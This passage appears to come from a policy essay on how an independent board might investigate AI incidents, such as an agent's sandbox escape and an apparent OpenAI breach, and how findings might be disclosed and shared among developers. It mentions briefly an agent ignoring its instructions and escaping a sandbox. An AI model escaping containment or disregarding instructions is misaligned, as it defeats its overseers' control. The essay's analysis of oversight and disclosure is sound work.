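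The board would need people who can read an agent's logs and judge how hard it was to escape from a sandbox, and developers are trying to hire the same people. It would also need access that the companies can't restrict. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face incident but did not let them assess the quality of its response. Arnold and Llerena want answers to such questions, including how long the company took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar events before and when it told the people affected.

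Publishing the findings would let investors and customers react to them and other developers learn from them, but attackers could learn from them too. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, which people generally need to know about, and security vulnerabilities, which can be dangerous to share. For example, an account of why an agent ignored its instructions may be safe to publish even when a description of the unpatched flaw it used is not.

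Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some of the information that competitors receive, though they admit that the tests involved may still identify the developer. They would also share the information only with developers that contribute their own, which gives companies a reason to take part. But when the information concerns a security flaw, excluding a company that hasn't contributed also endangers the people whom an attack on that company would harm. An authority could privately warn every vulnerable company as soon as it understands the flaw, then name the developer and publish the details once those companies have had time to fix it.
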